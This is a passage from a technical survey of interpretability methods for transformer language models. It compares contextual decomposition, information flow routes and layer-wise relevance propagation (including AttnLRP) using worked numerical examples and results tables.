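For IOI, Hsu and colleagues also compared individual heads at particular positions with the manual analysis. In Wang and colleagues' terms, duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it (S stands for the subject, "John"). The circuit also detects the repetition through previous-token heads, which mark the word after the first "John", and induction heads, which use that mark at the second.

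| Role | Heads the paper reports | Difference from the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | None |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | None |
| Backup name movers | L10H2, L10H6, L10H10 | Three of eight |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H10 | L8H6 not listed |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 | L5H10 in place of L6H9 |
| Duplicate-token heads | L3H0 | Its score mostly drowns out the others |
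| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Other heads also score high |

CD-T can find these backup name movers because they aren't fully dormant: they already depart from their mean activation in the ordinary run.

This comparison is easier than a blind search because Hsu and colleagues took the order of steps and the positions to examine from the manual analysis. They therefore tested whether CD-T picks out the known heads once someone has decided where to look. The size of the scores also varied greatly from one step to the next, and the researchers had no way to put them on a common scale.

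The S-inhibition heads are puzzling under the printed equations. They write only at the last position, where the name movers use this output to form a query. That query changes the attention to "Mary" and "John" through its products with the keys at those names. The S-inhibition heads contribute nothing to those keys, so their whole influence on the name movers' attention consists of cross terms, which CD-T counts as irrelevant. Only what a name mover copies from the last position itself can count as relevant.

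CD-T still ranked three of the four S-inhibition heads high, perhaps because the copied part happens to be large for the same heads or because the code uses a different rule. Hsu and colleagues also computed each head's relevance to the queries, keys and values and got similar results. The query scores don't pass through the softmax, so they don't have this problem and are better evidence that a head steers attention.

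### Choosing the mean without counterfactual prompts

CD-T uses only an average, so no prompt needs a matched partner. Hsu and colleagues describe the method as needing no examples made by hand, but in all three tests the average comes from specially altered prompts. The IOI prompts contain three unrelated names, the greater-than prompts require an end year before the starting century, and the docstring prompts have random argument names. The form of the task stays the same, so heads that respond only to the form get low scores.

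The first version of CD-T had used ordinary text. BERT was trained to read a tumour grade from pathology reports of prostate cancer patients, and each head's mean was taken over 500 reports. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the CD-T circuit retained 46.0% of the true label's logit on average, compared with 41.9% for a circuit found by path patching and about 1% for random heads. However, the CD-T circuit had 30 heads and the path patching circuit had 18 (counting heads at each position separately), so the CD-T circuit may have retained more because it was larger.

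*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) adapted the later version to ordinary text. The main task was to classify short Indonesian texts as negative, neutral or positive. The mean was taken over 75 texts, 25 with each label. This balance matters because the mean defines what counts as irrelevant. Suppose a head outputs 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. If the reference set has equal numbers of both, the mean is 0 and the head deviates from it by 1 on a positive text. If 90% of the set is positive, the mean is 0.8 and the deviation is only 0.2.

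They also replaced the unsigned score. At the output, a head's score is its relevant contribution to the correct label's logit minus its average contribution to the other labels. If it contributes 2 to "positive", 0.5 to "neutral" and −0.5 to "negative" on a positive text, its score is 2 − 0 = 2. For a target $t$ inside the model, they project the relevant part onto the corresponding direction in the unembedding matrix:

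$$R(s,t) = \frac{\beta_{s\to t}\cdot v}{\|v\|_2}, \qquad v = W_U(y_c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}_{other}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_{other}} W_U(y)$$

Here $\beta_{s\to t}$ is the part of the target that comes from head $s$, $y_c$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{Y}_{other}$ contains the other labels. A positive score means the contribution points towards the correct label. This score makes sense for heads that write the answer into the residual stream. It is less suitable for a target whose output matters because a later head uses it in a query, since that output needn't point towards any label.

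The search ran for three rounds on 75 correctly classified texts and selected the top 10% of heads each time. Pruning then removed heads to improve a weighted sum of two measures, the accuracy retained with only the circuit (70%) and the accuracy lost without it (30%). On average, 62.8 of the 512 heads remained in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 52.5 of 672 in the 3B model. The controls were equally large sets of other heads. Both measures are percentages of the full model's accuracy on Indonesian:

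| Set of heads | 1B, retained with only these | 1B, lost without these | 3B, retained with only these | 3B, lost without these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% | 73.4% | 53.9% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 43.0% | 14.1% | 37.9% | 4.3% |
| Heads with scores near zero | 41.2% | 1.8% | 37.5% | 9.8% |
| Heads with negative scores | 39.1% | 3.9% | 34.8% | 31.3% |

The circuit clearly contains heads that the task needs. The 1B model classifies about 73.5% of Indonesian texts correctly. Random heads retain 43.0% of that accuracy, or about 32%, which is no better than guessing among three labels. But pruning optimized only the circuit, not the controls, for these two measures, which accounts for some of the gap. The study also doesn't compare the circuit with one found by patching.

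Heads with negative scores are supposed to push against the correct label, but removing them from the 3B model surprisingly reduces its accuracy by 31.3%. Either these heads also help in ways that the score doesn't measure, or the rest of the model relies on their presence. A negative score therefore doesn't reliably show that a head is harmful.

Nur'aini and colleagues tested the same Indonesian circuit on four related languages. In Buginese, the 1B model retained 102.6% of its accuracy with only the circuit, but this is weak evidence because the full model gets just 39% of Buginese texts right. Guessing would retain about 85% of that accuracy, and random heads retained 87.8%. Removing the circuit is a more informative test. It reduced accuracy by 17.3% in Buginese and by 34.9% to 43.3% in the other three languages, more than any control did.

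With zero ablation instead of mean ablation, removing the circuit still did the most damage on average in both models. But in the 3B model, keeping only the heads with scores near zero retained 69.9% accuracy, while keeping only the circuit retained 64.0%. The researchers also tried XNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, removing the circuit again did more damage than removing any control, but the circuit alone retained less of the accuracy than it had on the sentiment task.

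The purpose of finding the circuit was to adapt a model to a new language by training only the circuit's heads and the normalization layers, on 25 to 100 examples. In the 1B model, this raised average accuracy in the four languages from 49.8% to 54.4%, but training random heads outside the circuit raised it almost as much, to 53.6%. The accuracy gain is therefore weak evidence that CD-T found the right heads, and that claim depends on the ablation results.

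This version needs no counterfactual prompts, but it needs labelled examples and a short list of possible answers. The direction $v$ is undefined without that list, so applying the method to open-ended text would require another way to specify what counts as support for an output.

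## Information flow routes

Contextual decomposition tracks one source at a time forward through the model. Ferrando and Voita instead find information flow routes by working backward from the final vector, which produces the prediction, using the activations stored from a single forward pass.

In the information flow routes graph, the nodes are states of the residual stream, with two per layer at every position, one after the attention block and one after the MLP. The edges are the operations that lead from one state to the next. They are attention heads and MLPs, which are usually nodes in circuit graphs, and the residual connection, which passes a state on unchanged. A head can therefore appear as several edges, one for each pair of positions it connects.

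### Attention as a sum of vectors

A head's output is a weighted sum over source tokens, $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) criticized the common practice of judging which tokens a head uses by its attention weights alone, because the length of $f(x_j)$ matters just as much. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

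Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT, which puts a separator token after each passage. Many heads pay most attention to this token, and earlier researchers had suspected that attending to it lets a head do nothing. They found that the separator adds little, because the higher its attention weight, the shorter its transformed vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, with rarer words having longer vectors, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

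*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extended the analysis to the rest of the attention block. In the models tested, a token's new vector came mostly from its own previous state and much less from other tokens.

For a model that normalizes before attention, such as GPT-2 or Llama 2, the state after the attention block is

$$x_i^{A} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j L_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

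apart from biases. Here $L_j$ is the frozen normalization at position $j$, written as a matrix. With the attention weights frozen too, the terms add up to exactly the state that the model computed. At the last position of a 20-token prompt, a layer with 12 heads gives 240 attention terms, plus one for the residual connection.

### Scoring a term by its distance from the sum

Length ignores direction, so two equally long vectors get the same score even if one points along the sum and the other against it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead score each vector by how close it is to the sum. Ferrando and Voita took their formula from this method, which is called ALTI. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

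$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\big)$$

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the L1 norm, again adds up the absolute values of the entries. Suppose three vectors add up to $y = (3, 1)$, which has a norm of 4:

| Vector | Distance from the sum | Proximity | Importance | Share by length |
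|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| (−1, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The last column divides each vector's L1 norm by the sum of all three norms. It treats the second and third vectors alike, whereas the importance formula assigns nonzero importance only to the one that points along the vectors' sum.

ALTI multiplies the scores through all the layers to measure how much each input token matters. To test it on BERT, the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens from short film reviews and measured how far the probability of the predicted sentiment fell. The average drop was 0.134 when they scored vectors by length, 0.300 when they used Euclidean distance from the sum, and 0.317 when they used L1 distance. The best gradient method produced a drop of 0.223. They chose L1 because a few entries in a transformer's vectors are far larger than the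 rest, and Euclidean distance squares the entries, which would let these dominate.

However, L1 distances depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating all three vectors in the example by 45 degrees changes the importances to 1, 0 and 0, although the vectors' lengths and the angles between them stay the same. Euclidean distance doesn't depend on the axes, but it has its own drawback.

### From scores to routes

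The search has a single parameter, the threshold $\tau$:

1. Start from the last state of the residual stream at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Split this state into the MLP's output and the state before the MLP, and score both.
3. Split the state before the MLP into the residual connection and one vector per head and source token, and score all of them.
4. Keep every edge with an importance above $\tau$, and continue from the states at the other end of these edges.
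5. Stop at the embeddings.

Several heads can connect the same two positions. Ferrando and Voita discard the vectors that score below the threshold $\tau$, rescale the rest, and then add up the scores. If $\tau$ is 0.04, three heads that each supply 3% from the same token are all dropped, even though they supply 9% together. The researchers report no significant difference between this method and adding the scores before applying the threshold.

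The threshold applies to each sum separately. Suppose one edge supplies 5% of the final state, and a second edge supplies 5% of the state that the first edge reads from. Both pass a threshold of 4%. ALTI would multiply the two shares and get 0.25%, but the route search doesn't multiply shares, so it may keep edges with very little influence on the prediction.

The search also keeps any head that writes a large share of some state on the route, regardless of which later component uses its output. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit get no credit for steering attention when the attention weights are frozen. They can still enter the graph because they write to the state at the last position, but the graph would not show that their output influences where the name movers attend.

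### Suppression, logits and MLPs

The proximity of a vector is how much the norm of the sum falls when we remove that vector, with any rise counted as zero. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), which applies the method to models of symbolic music, defines its score this way. Removing (−1, 0) from the example changes the sum from (3, 1) to (4, 1), but the vector scores zero because the norm rises from 4 to 5.

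A vector that points in the same direction as the sum can also score zero if other vectors cancel most of what it adds. For example, (3, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to (1, 0). Removing the first leaves a vector of norm 2, and removing the second leaves a vector of norm 3. Both norms exceed the sum's norm of 1, so both vectors score zero and the importance formula divides zero by zero. The large residual term usually prevents this extreme case in a transformer. But Patrawala and colleagues found partial cancellation between successive layers in Llama 3 and Gemma, which suggests that the formula could miss many corrections.

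A suppressing head can still score above zero. Real residual vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and a head can oppose the sum in some of them and agree with it in others. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which make the right name less likely, could therefore have a positive importance, and that score wouldn't distinguish them from heads that help.

A related limit is that the scores measure importance to the local vector, not to the logit of a chosen token. Suppose (3, 1) is the final state, and the second entry alone determines whether the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Then (0, 1) supplies the whole preference, but its importance is only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for (4, 0), which supplies none of it. If the first entry determines the preference instead, (−1, 0) lowers it by 1 but still scores zero. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for ALTI, which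 ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and so can't explain each possible output separately.

A single threshold can favor MLPs over attention heads, because each MLP enters the graph as one block while attention is split into many terms. Suppose the attention block and the MLP each supply 20% of the sum they join, and the attention block consists of 240 equal terms. The MLP scores 0.2 and each attention term scores less than 0.001, so a threshold of 0.04 keeps the MLP and drops every head. Ferrando and Voita expect MLPs to score higher than heads for this reason and suggest separate thresholds, but they didn't try them.

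The graph also doesn't show which parts of its input an MLP used, because the search continues from the whole state that entered the MLP. The search scores heads by their share of that state, so it could drop a head whose small output activates an important neuron. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects more broadly that scores derived from attention leave out the rest of the layer. It proposes a score for the whole layer and reports better results with it.

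Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) partly filled these gaps with *LM Transparency Tool*, interactive software that they tested on models with up to 30 billion parameters. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so the tool can list the neurons that contributed most to it. It also projects the output of a head, neuron or block onto the vocabulary to show which tokens it promotes or suppresses. For example, given a prompt about a war that began in 1732, it shows an MLP in OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, promoting numbers above 32. However, the search still relies on the local scores to select the edges.

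### Comparison with patching circuits

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with the circuits found by hand for IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its edges passed a threshold of 0.03, then measured how often each head was active. On both tasks, the heads from those circuits were among the most active. The method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 IOI prompts, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

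Many other heads were active too, including the generic heads that disappear from the IOI results when we subtract the results for prompts with three different names. The subtraction also showed that previous-token heads, which belong to the manual circuit, matter about equally on both kinds of prompt. The routes for OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, were similar on both tasks.

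This comparison measures overlap. Ferrando and Voita didn't ablate the rest of the model to test whether the routes alone could perform the task. The benchmark *MIB* therefore classes the method as non-causal and tests it alongside methods that use interventions.

Ferrando and Voita use the greater-than task to argue that patching is fragile, since its results depend on a template that someone has to choose. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had taken their replacement activations from prompts whose first year ends in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". Ferrando and Voita found that all the heads active on the original prompts were also active on these. When they changed the ending to 00, the greater-than heads became less active. Their explanation is that with 01, the model still has to compare years, because 00 would be too early.

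However, equal activity on the two prompts is consistent with the patching result. After 1732, a head might promote years above 32, and after 1701 it might promote years above 01. Its output could make up the same share of the residual vector both times but affect the logits differently. Patching detects this difference because it replaces one output with the other, whereas the activity count shows only whether the share exceeds the threshold. The evidence for fragility also comes from the information flow scores, and the paper reports no patching experiment with the 00 template.

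A defender of patching can also reply that the second prompt defines the question, so different templates should be expected to give different results. Replacing 32 with 01 tests which components carry information about the particular year, while a template that needs less comparison tests something else. This reply is convincing when the researcher knows exactly what differs between the prompts, but less so when nobody can predict what changing 01 to 00 will alter in the model. In that case, the activity scores are a useful check on the template.

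Ferrando and Voita also point out that their method avoids self-repair because it makes no interventions that later components could respond to, although it misses dormant backups, like other contribution methods.

### General patterns in Llama 2

Because the method doesn't need matched prompts, it can describe how a model processes ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita ran Meta's open model Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from a large collection of web text. For each token, they recorded how important every head and MLP was at that position. They then plotted these lists of importance scores with t-SNE, which places similar lists close together on a plane, to see which tokens the model processes in similar ways.

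Function words such as prepositions and articles formed clusters by part of speech. Content words mostly formed one large cluster, although verbs were somewhat separate from nouns. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one. They also differed clearly between the first piece of a word and later pieces. Numbers likewise split into one cluster for first digits and another for later digits.

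Ferrando and Voita highlight two kinds of head: previous-token heads and subword-merging heads. A head is a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its influence comes from the token just before. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Subword-merging heads, found in the lower layers, bring information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. They do almost nothing at the first piece, where there is nothing to merge. Both definitions use each token's contribution within the head, because attention weights alone can be misleading.

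One small cluster contained 826 tokens, of which 823 were the first period in a text. At these positions, nearly all heads and MLPs contributed little to the residual stream, except in the first and last few layers. Up to the last three layers, later tokens attended to the period as they do to the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This happened even when the period didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". This pattern would be hard to find with patching, because a researcher would have to suspect it before writing the prompts.

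Other heads specialize in certain kinds of text. Ferrando and Voita repeated the measurement on computer code, on arithmetic, and on translations of the same texts into Russian, Italian and Spanish. The heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text, and different heads were especially important for code and for the foreign languages. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were specific to each. Ferrando and Voita found no heads specific to one foreign language.

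To check what the specialized heads write, they factored each head's combined value and output matrix and projected the main output directions onto the vocabulary. Some directions in the code heads promoted names such as "Xcode", "iPhone" and "Java", and some in the non-English heads promoted tokens from several languages. This check uses only the weights, so it is independent evidence for what the heads do. Without ablations, it is unclear how much the model's performance in a domain depends on these heads.

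### Changes to the method in 2026

Later work has kept the backward search more often than the scoring formula. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026), a related single-pass method, scores each attention edge by its attention weight times the length of the value vector. Unlike information flow routes, it also includes a causal check, which switches off the selected edges, rescales the remaining attention weights, and compares the damage with that from ten random sets of edges of the same size. *Harmonic Circuit* keeps the idea behind the formula but adds up all the heads between two positions before scoring them, so heads that cancel each other out add nothing to the score. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses information flow routes as one of seven baselines for finding which input tokens led to a vision-language model's answer.

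The most thorough changes come from research into how much of a model is necessary for ordinary next-token prediction. Patching was unsuitable because arbitrary text has no standard counterfactual. The number of edges is also enormous. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 5,022,103 edges for 100 tokens when each head and source token is counted separately.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, kept the threshold search but dropped the proximity formula, which they found correlated poorly with how well a subgraph reproduces the model's output probabilities. They scored each edge by the L1 norm of its vector instead. In 13 models, the error fell roughly in proportion to the size of the subgraph. For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, subgraphs averaging 30% of the edges recovered little more than the most likely token. They concluded that language models generally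 compute densely, which would make small circuits hard to find.

A few months later, the same group reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026). They now divided each edge's norm by the total for all edges entering the same node. Instead of using a threshold, the search repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge available until it had the desired number. In 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph reproduced the top 40 to 60% of the probability mass.

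The division by node probably explains much of the reversal. Residual vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a threshold on raw length favours late layers. But about 80% of the edges in the small core came from the early and early-middle layers. The studies also used different models and text lengths, so the cause isn't certain. Either way, how sparse a model appears depends heavily on the search.

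The second study also compared scoring formulas. Scores based on length consistently reproduced the model's output better than proximity or cosine similarity, the reverse of ALTI's result on BERT. The two tests measure different things, since ALTI's removed words from the input and this one removed edges from the model. Length scores may do better here because they count vectors that oppose the sum. In the example with (3, 1), the length score gives (−1, 0) a share of 1/6, whereas proximity gives it nothing. A subgraph that leaves out such vectors keeps what they would have cancelled, so its sums are too large.

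Kervadec and colleagues tested their subgraphs by setting all other edges to zero. They got consistent results with a gentler ablation, which removed attention edges before the softmax so that the remaining weights still added up to one. Their subgraphs also beat random ones that kept all residual connections and favoured MLPs. This is direct evidence that a search using a single forward pass can find a small set of edges sufficient for a prediction, though their search used a different score from the one Ferrando and Voita proposed.

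## Layer-wise relevance propagation through attention and normalization

The information flow routes method scores a component by its share of the vector it is added to, regardless of how that vector affects the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts with one output logit, or the difference between two, and passes it backward through the layers, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to show which pixels an image classifier had used.

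The backward pass assigns a score, called relevance, to every activation it reaches. A researcher studying components can therefore stop the pass before the input, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) did to score the heads in a transformer's encoder. The method is based on conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer should add up to the output being explained.

### The rules for a linear layer

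Suppose a neuron $j$ computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$ and has relevance $R_j$. The basic rule, the 0-rule, divides $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two neurons. Neuron A computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 = 4 - 3 = 1$, and neuron B computes $x_1 + 2x_2 = 2 + 2 = 4$. The output is $2A + B = 6$, so A has a relevance of 2 and B has a relevance of 4. A passes $\tfrac{4}{1}\cdot 2 = 8$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{-3}{1}\cdot 2 = -6$ to $x_2$. B passes 2 to each. The totals are 10 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$, which add up to the output, 6.

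These are also the scores from gradient times input. The relevance of A and B is their activation times the gradient of the output, $R_j = z_j\,\partial f/\partial z_j$. Substituting this into the 0-rule cancels $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The same step works for the next layer down, and so on to the input.

Large contributions nearly cancel in A, which inflates the scores. To limit this, the epsilon-rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which also prevents division by zero. The gamma-rule gives positive contributions extra weight. For a neuron with a positive activation, and with $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}^+$ for its positive part, input $i$ receives the share

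$$\frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}$$

As γ grows, this approaches a rule that ignores negative contributions altogether. Applied to the step from the two neurons to the inputs, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Epsilon-rule, ε = 1 | 5.6 | −1.4 | 4.2 |
| Gamma-rule, γ = 1 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
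| Positive contributions only | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 6 to 10, so $x_2$ lowers the output. The 0-rule and the epsilon-rule give $x_2$ a negative score, but the gamma-rule gives it a positive one, even though it conserves the total. The gamma-rule can therefore mislead a circuit study that has to tell helpful components from harmful ones. The rule comes from work on images, where it reduces noise. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, saw little such noise in language models and used the epsilon-rule there.

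### How normalization makes relevance vanish

If the 0-rule is just gradient times input, we might expect to apply gradient times input to a whole transformer. This fails at the first normalization layer. Suppose a layer divides the vector $x = (4, 3)$ by its length, 5, to get $y = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the output is $f = 10y_1 = 8$. (RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, does the same up to a constant factor.) The gradient of $f$ is 0.72 for the first entry and −0.96 for the second, so the scores are

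$$4 \cdot 0.72 = 2.88, \qquad 3 \cdot (-0.96) = -2.88$$

The gradient-times-input scores add up to 0 rather than 8. This happens for every input, because doubling $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged. By Euler's theorem, the scores sum to the output times its degree of homogeneity, which was 2 for a gated MLP and is 0 here.

In practice, layer normalization adds a small constant δ to the variance before dividing, so a fraction $\delta/(\mathrm{Var}[x]+\delta)$ of the relevance remains. With a variance of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about a millionth. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derived this result and named the effect relevance collapse. GPT-2 normalizes the last residual vector before computing the logits, so the relevance scores for that vector's entries nearly cancel, however large the logit is.

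### Why attention breaks conservation

An attention head uses its input twice, to compute the values it copies and the weights that set how much of each value it copies. For example, suppose a head reads two tokens with the values 1 and −1, its keys equal its values, and its query is 1. The attention scores are then also 1 and −1. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

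Gradient times input gives 1.09 to the first token, 0.09 to the second and 0.42 to the query, for a total of 1.60. Scaling every input by $\alpha$ multiplies the values by $\alpha$ and the attention scores by $\alpha^2$, so the total is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, v)$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights, $v_i$ the values and $s_i$ the scores, and the covariance treats the weights as probabilities. The first term is the output, 0.76. The surplus, 0.84, arises because the head attends more to tokens with higher values. Ali and colleagues point out that scores and values are likely to covary in real heads too, since both come from the same tokens. Some heads will then get too much relevance and others too little.

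### Freezing the denominator and the attention weights

Ali and colleagues repair both operations by treating part of each as a constant. Their LN-rule freezes the denominator of the normalization, which leaves a linear map. In the example, $f$ becomes $10x_1/5$, and the scores are 8 for the first entry and 0 for the second. Their AH-rule (for "attention head") freezes the attention weights and applies the 0-rule to the values:

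$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$, and $y_j$ is the head's output at $j$. The two tokens in the toy head now get 0.88 and −0.12, and the query gets zero, for a total of 0.76.

The researchers checked whether relevance was conserved by comparing the model's output with the sum of the relevance scores at its input. Under the new rules, the sum stayed close to the output for film reviews and for digits that a transformer read as graphs. The small deviations probably came from bias terms. On the digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output.

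They then tested the scores on nine datasets by adding tokens (or nodes of a graph) to an empty input, most relevant first, and measuring how quickly the right answer became likely. Using both rules gave the best result on all nine. But on short film reviews, most of the gain came from the LN-rule. Gradient times input scored 0.847, the AH-rule alone 0.855, the LN-rule alone 0.907, and the two together 0.908. On longer reviews, the AH-rule alone did slightly worse than gradient times input. The AH-rule helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens and measured the error in the logits. There, adding it to the LN-rule reduced the error on the short reviews from 1.78 to 1.56.

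### A frozen copy of the model

Neither rule needs special propagation code. Ali and colleagues mark the frozen quantities as constants in the model's own code, then compute gradient times input. In effect, this builds a second model that gives the same output on the current prompt but has different gradients. Arora and colleagues, who call it a replacement model, freeze three things:

| Operation | In the model | In the frozen copy |
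|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i / \sqrt{\overline{x^2}+\delta}$ | the square root is constant |
| SiLU | $x_i\,\sigma(x_i)$ | $\sigma(x_i)$ is constant |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_{qk}v_k$ | $A_{qk}$ is constant |

For a model with ordinary MLPs, the copy is linear apart from constants. The relevance of a component is then its activation times the copy's gradient, summed over the entries of the vector. This counts every path from the component to the logit, including paths through later heads. Gated MLPs also need the half rule because they still multiply two inputs.

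Arras and colleagues note that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues', left out the rule for the MLP's activation function. Some comparisons with "frozen attention" therefore also involve an MLP without that rule.

In the frozen copy, a head's relevance includes its effects through later layers as well as its direct effect on the logit. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit directly, and a later head copies 40% of that with the opposite sign. The first head's direct contribution is 2, but its relevance is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. LRP therefore accounts for later corrections that are missed when each layer is scored separately, provided the correction passes through values and not through a change in attention.

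However, relevance adds up to the output only across a complete cut through the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. In this example, the later head has a relevance of −0.8, so the two heads' scores add up to 0.4, although the logit is 1.2, because the correction counts against both heads. Summing the scores of all heads in a model therefore does not give a share of the logit.

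### Sending relevance through the softmax

Freezing attention leaves queries and keys with no relevance, so Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP to assign them some. The method freezes the normalization denominator, passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and handles attention in three steps.

First, the product of weights and values divides its relevance equally between the two. With $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, the weight $A_{ji}$ receives

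$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the value $V_{ip}$ receives the same terms summed over $j$. Second, the softmax passes the weights' relevance to the attention scores $z_i$:

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i \sum_k R(A_k)\Big)$$

Third, each score divides its relevance equally between the query and the key. (Both product rules also use a small ε in the denominator.)

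The softmax rule is also gradient times input. If $R(A_i) = A_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the weight $A_i$, the rule becomes $z_i A_i(g_i - \sum_k A_k g_k)$, and the factor multiplying $z_i$ is the ordinary gradient through a softmax. So AttnLRP also amounts to gradient times input in an altered copy of the model with the same output. This copy leaves the softmax unchanged but halves the gradient at each product.

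The rule doesn't conserve relevance, by design. A softmax gives weights of $1/N$ even when all $N$ scores are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that something like a bias should absorb the part of the output that the scores don't explain. Earlier methods forced conservation by spreading this part over the scores or by passing relevance straight through. That can give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step backward then divides by zero. On a question about a Wikipedia article, both approaches produced relevance scores up to about 10¹⁵ in size, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* had described a similar problem in residual connections, where the relevance scores of the two branches can grow very large with opposite signs while their sum stays constant.

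For the toy head, the rules compare with ablation like this (the rows may not add up exactly because of rounding):

| Rule | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 1.60 |
| Freeze the attention weights | 0.88 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Set to zero | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.82 |

In this case, gradient times input violates conservation the most, but its scores come closest to the effects of ablation. Conservation keeps the scores on the scale of the output but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

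### The evidence for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. For question answering, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews (area) | Llama 2 7B, next word (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
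|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% | 10% |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP did best in the first three columns and tied in the last with a method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. The large gap on Mixtral is weak evidence about attention, because Achtibat and colleagues attribute it to Mixtral's expert layers and gated MLPs, which contain operations that the earlier rules didn't handle. On Flan-T5, the gap is only three points. On an image transformer, frozen attention scored 2.53 with the epsilon-rule and 6.06 with the gamma-rule, while AttnLRP with the gamma-rule scored 6.19. Nearly all of the gain from 2.53 to 6.19 therefore came from changing the rule for linear layers.

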